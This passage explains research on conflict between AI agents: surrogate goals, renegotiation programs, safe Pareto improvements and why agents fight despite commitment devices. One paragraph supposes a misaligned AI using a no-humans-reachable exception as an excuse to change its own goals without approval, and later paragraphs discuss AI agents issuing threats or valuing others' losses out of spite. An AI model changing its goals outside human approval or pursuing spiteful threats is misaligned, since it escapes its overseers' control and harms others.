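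Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before choosing its demands has a stake in avoiding the threats those demands may provoke. If it chooses its demands first, it may set them too high because it expects the damage to fall on the surrogate goal.

Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The agenda gives the example of a company that forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war killed the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human. The exception would need great care, because a misaligned AI could use it as an excuse to change its goals in other ways.

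Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection, that an improvement on an agent's default strategy may not be the agent's best choice. B's government might do better with a different strategy, such as refusing all threats. Renegotiation programs partly avoid this objection because they can improve on any original program. Surrogate goals are more vulnerable to it, since B must keep giving in over a warehouse it doesn't value.

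### Causes that commitment and disclosure can't remove

In 2022 Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni classified the reasons rational agents might fight, which include private information and the inability to make credible commitments. Agents that were good enough at revealing facts and making binding commitments could overcome both problems, though perhaps not in time. Early in the development of powerful AI, an agent might think the necessary technology too risky to adopt, and some of the necessary checks might take too much computation.

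They list two further causes of conflict that commitment and disclosure alone can't remove. One is failure to coordinate, as when A and B both lock in demands of 60. A and B know each other's strength and can bind themselves perfectly, but still fight. Safe Pareto improvements can reduce the damage, but only if the agents settle on one before they clash.

The other cause is a preference for conflict. If A values B's losses for their own sake, A has no reason to threaten an empty warehouse when it could threaten the data centre. Better commitment devices would only make A's threats more believable. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest avoiding training environments that reward spite, which they think might reduce conflict even if developers fail to align an AI's other goals.
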